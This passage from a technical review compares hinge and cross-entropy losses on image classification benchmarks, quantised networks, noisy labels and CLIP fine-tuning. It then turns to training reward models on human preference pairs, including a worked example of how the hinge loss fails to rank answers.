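| MNIST | 50 | 93.18% | 93.59% | -0.41 | 0.13 |
| MNIST | 500 | 98.06% | 97.99% | +0.07 | 0.04 |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 99.29% | 99.25% | +0.04 | 0.01 |
| SVHN | 50 | 78.77% | 78.51% | +0.26 | 1.06 |
| SVHN | 500 | 95.00% | 95.45% | -0.45 | 0.09 |
| SVHN | 5,000 | 97.96% | 98.01% | -0.05 | 0.02 |
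| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 66.28% | 66.98% | -0.70 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 77.58% | 78.04% | -0.46 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 87.60% | 87.88% | -0.28 | 0.08 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the two losses are competitive with each other. Run-to-run variation doesn't explain all nine differences, since six are more than three standard errors from zero, and five of those six favour the logistic loss. But the differences are small. The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000 pictures of cats and dogs, so 0.28 percentage points is about six pictures, and a different 2,000 might reverse the order. Both losses also used the same learning rate, and a slightly better one for the hinge loss might reverse the order too. Despite the faster convergence rates predicted for the hinge loss, it trails on cats and dogs at every training-set size, though by less as the size grows.

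Geiger and colleagues took existing code for a highly accurate CIFAR-10 network and replaced cross-entropy with a one-vs-rest hinge loss. They call it the hinge loss, but their formula squares each term. Three runs had test errors of 3.61%, 3.65% and 3.82%. Their single run with cross-entropy had 3.72%, and the code's developers report 3.68%. The hinge runs differ from each other by more than their average differs from cross-entropy, so the comparison shows no difference between the losses. With so few runs, however, it could easily miss a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Because the code was written for cross-entropy, the result is more favourable to the squared hinge than a tie alone would suggest.

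Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) also found a near-tie in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*. On MNIST, their cross-entropy network reached 99.4% accuracy and their hinge baseline 99.2%, after a search over settings on 5,000 held-out images. The gap is 20 test images, which is less than two standard deviations if the mistakes are independent. The hinge baseline also included a small amount of cross-entropy, so it doesn't test the hinge loss alone. On CIFAR-10, both reached about 90% accuracy with a residual network of 58 convolutional layers.

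### A comparison with separate tuning and repeated runs

The best-controlled of the older comparisons favours cross-entropy. In *EXACT*, Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2022) tuned each loss with 50 random settings, using a fifth of the training data for validation, and then trained five networks per loss. They used a ten-layer convolutional network for MNIST and wide residual networks for the other datasets. They tried the optimisers SGD, Adam and ASAM, the last of which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The table gives the average test accuracies.

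| Optimiser | Loss | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Cross-entropy | 99.64% | 97.56% | 95.54% | 80.18% |
| SGD | Hinge | 99.68% | 97.06% | 94.36% | 79.42% |
| Adam | Cross-entropy | 99.58% | 96.14% | 94.26% | 71.31% |
| Adam | Hinge | 99.61% | 95.85% | 93.17% | 58.03% |
| ASAM | Cross-entropy | 99.65% | 97.46% | 96.23% | 82.40% |
| ASAM | Hinge | 99.71% | 96.34% | 95.45% | 77.66% |

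On MNIST the hinge loss is ahead by three to six images out of 10,000, which is practically a tie. Cross-entropy is ahead in all nine other comparisons, by 0.29 to 13.28 points, and each gap is more than twice its standard error. Karpukhin and colleagues had no obvious stake in which of the two did better, because they were promoting a third loss, which was the most accurate in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The tuning was slightly uneven, though, because the 50 settings covered the learning rate and gradient clipping threshold for cross-entropy, but had to cover the required margin as well for the hinge loss.

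The same paper found no such deficit for linear models. On ten tabular data sets, the hinge loss had higher test accuracy on five, cross-entropy had higher accuracy on two, and they tied on three. On one of these data sets, a standard logistic regression program, which also minimises cross-entropy, beat the paper's cross-entropy training by 2.4 points. That is larger than the gap between hinge and cross-entropy on any of the ten, so the method used to minimise a loss can affect accuracy more than the choice of loss.

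In *MCEL*, Yayla and Kumar (2026) report a more serious failure in quantised networks, which store each weight in a few bits and run on cheap hardware where some of those bits may flip. A modified hinge loss had earlier made binarised networks, which have only two possible weight values, more tolerant of such errors. When Yayla and Kumar used it for networks with more weight levels, accuracy was substantially lower than with cross-entropy, and in many cases training didn't converge. They give no figures for either result. They attribute the failure to structural differences between the two kinds of network, such as ReLU activations in place of binary ones, but don't test that explanation separately.

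The proposed remedy adds a margin to cross-entropy. It limits the size of the scores and subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so the network has to produce a larger lead. For a 4-bit network classifying pictures of clothing, with 1% of the bits flipped, this raised accuracy by about 15 points over ordinary cross-entropy. Wanting large score margins is therefore not in itself a reason to choose the hinge loss.

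### Do clean labels explain the near-ties?

Kim and colleagues attribute cross-entropy's success on images to the labels being almost certain. If that is also why the two losses perform alike, their performance should differ more as the labels become noisier. Several experiments have changed the labels, but their results conflict on which loss benefits.

Janocha and Czarnecki trained MNIST networks on partly wrong labels and found the hinge losses more robust than cross-entropy in deep networks but less robust in linear models. Elsayed and colleagues compared eight models on MNIST with up to 80% of the labels replaced at random. The four best were the cross-entropy model and three that applied a hinge to an approximate distance from the decision boundary, measured at several layers of the network, instead of to the scores. The ordinary hinge baseline was not among them. With 80% of the labels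 replaced, the best distance-based model had an accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. This supports penalising small distances from the boundary, but not the usual hinge loss.

Tang's face images are a natural example of noisy labels, since people are estimated to classify only 65% to 68% of them correctly. The squared hinge did better than cross-entropy on these images, but the theory that favours the plain hinge on ambiguous data doesn't predict this, because the squared hinge has the same square-root bound on excess classification error as the logistic loss.

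CLIP models learn to give an image and its own caption a higher similarity score than the image and another image's caption. Some of those other captions also describe the image, so treating them as wrong is a labelling mistake. *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026) fine-tunes these transformers with a squared hinge on the score differences, so that training stops pushing a caption away once the gap is large enough. The hinge improved retrieval of photographs and captions when the training pairs had no further labels, but the version without it did better when true labels showed which captions were really wrong. The experiment tested retrieval with a combined loss, not plain classification, but it helps show when a flat region is useful because it varied the reliability of the labels while keeping the rest of the method similar.

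Another possible reason for near-ties is that large networks fit all their training data with either loss, so the choice of loss matters less. This would be consistent with work by Hui and Belkin, cited in *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), in which squared error did about as well as cross-entropy in classification, or better. But the comparisons above don't test this explanation. A test would need to vary the size of the network under both losses and report training accuracy as well as test accuracy. Without training accuracies, we can't tell whether the hinge networks that reached only 58% on CIFAR-100 fitted their training data but generalised badly, or never fitted it.

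### Why cross-entropy is the usual choice

The clearest practical advantage of cross-entropy is that it gives probabilities. A language model generates text by drawing each next word from a probability distribution, which hinge scores don't supply. This explains why people use cross-entropy, but it isn't a reason to expect fewer classification errors.

The hinge loss also has a practical advantage when the user needs only labels and the network can fit the training set. Training ends by itself once the loss reaches zero, so nobody has to decide when to stop.

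In theory, a large number of classes might favour cross-entropy, because common multiclass hinge losses are inconsistent. Karpukhin and colleagues used the same architecture for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which allows a rough check. From 10 to 100 classes, the gap between the losses grew from 1.09 to 13.28 points with Adam and from 0.78 to 4.74 with ASAM, but shrank from 1.18 to 0.76 with SGD. If the number of classes alone explained the gap, it should have grown with every optimiser. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more classes from that of fewer images per class.

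The dependence on the optimiser and the failures to converge in quantised networks both suggest that the hinge loss is sometimes harder to minimise well. Zhong found a related problem with a loss outside the hinge family, the mean absolute error between predicted probabilities and labels. Over three runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with it were clearly less accurate than those trained with the logistic loss, partly because it was difficult to optimise. Janocha and Czarnecki had also found that loss slow to train, and traced this to its gradient, which vanishes for badly misclassified examples. The hinge loss's gradient doesn't vanish for such examples, so any difficulty in minimising it would need a different explanation.

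One possible explanation is the corner in the plain hinge, which the squared hinge and the logistic loss don't have. Tang found that the squared hinge did slightly better than the plain one most of the time, and Janocha and Czarnecki found that squaring improved both speed and final accuracy. Geiger and colleagues also used the squared hinge when they found a tie with cross-entropy. These studies differ in many other ways, including how they combine the classes, so the pattern is only suggestive, but the squared one-vs-rest form is a good starting point for trying a hinge loss on images.

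Comparisons may be biased toward cross-entropy because researchers have developed architectures and settings mostly with that loss. Janocha and Czarnecki chose a simple network to avoid this bias. But Geiger and colleagues got good results by changing only the loss in code written for cross-entropy, so the bias can't always be large.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning on the hinge loss can teach a transformer functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. The proof extends to the logistic and exponential losses if its condition is suitably adjusted. Changing the loss rescales the gradients that separate relevant bits from irrelevant ones, but it doesn't directly change which bits are relevant, so the theorem gives little reason to prefer one loss over another.

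### Training on preference pairs

Developers of language models often have people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, then use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number called its reward. Choosing the preferred answer is a two-class problem, and the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one replaces the score margin. If the rewards are 2.1 and 1.4, the difference is 0.7, the hinge loss is 0.3 and the logistic loss is 0.403.

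The logistic loss is the default objective for reward models (*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the rewards. Maximising the likelihood of the observed choices under this model is the same as minimising the logistic loss.

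*Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested the hinge loss max(0, m - (r_c - r_r)), where r_c and r_r are the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers and m is the required margin. It also tested several other losses intended to increase the gap between the two rewards. The project nevertheless uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss as its own training objective, which suggests that the hinge loss brought no decisive gain but gives little indication of how close the two losses were in performance.

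Results on images may not carry over to predicting preferences, because preference labels are much less certain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that preferences are not ground truth, because two reasonable people may disagree and a person may reward a confident answer that is wrong. If the two losses perform alike on photographs because the labels are clean, there is less reason to expect them to do so on preferences.

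Disagreement also causes a problem for the hinge loss when a reward model has to rank more than two answers. Suppose people compare three answers equally often, and prefer A to B 51% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 61% of the time. Minimising the expected logistic loss gives A a reward about 0.04 higher than B's, and B a reward about 0.41 higher than C's. Minimising the expected hinge loss with m = 1 gives A and B the same reward, 1 higher than C's. Raising A's reward would lower the loss on comparisons with B by 0.02 per unit, but raise it on comparisons with C by 0.39 per unit. The hinge loss therefore fails to rank A above B, even with unlimited data and no restrictions on the rewards.

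The size of the difference between two answers' rewards matters as well as its sign, because developers then train the language model to earn high rewards. For a single pair of answers, the ideal difference under the hinge loss, unlike under the logistic loss, doesn't depend on the size of the majority preferring one answer, so a near-tie would count as much as an almost unanimous choice. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its calibration and its effect on later behaviour, as well as by its accuracy on held-out pairs. Comparing the losses by pairwise accuracy alone would miss this distinction between them.
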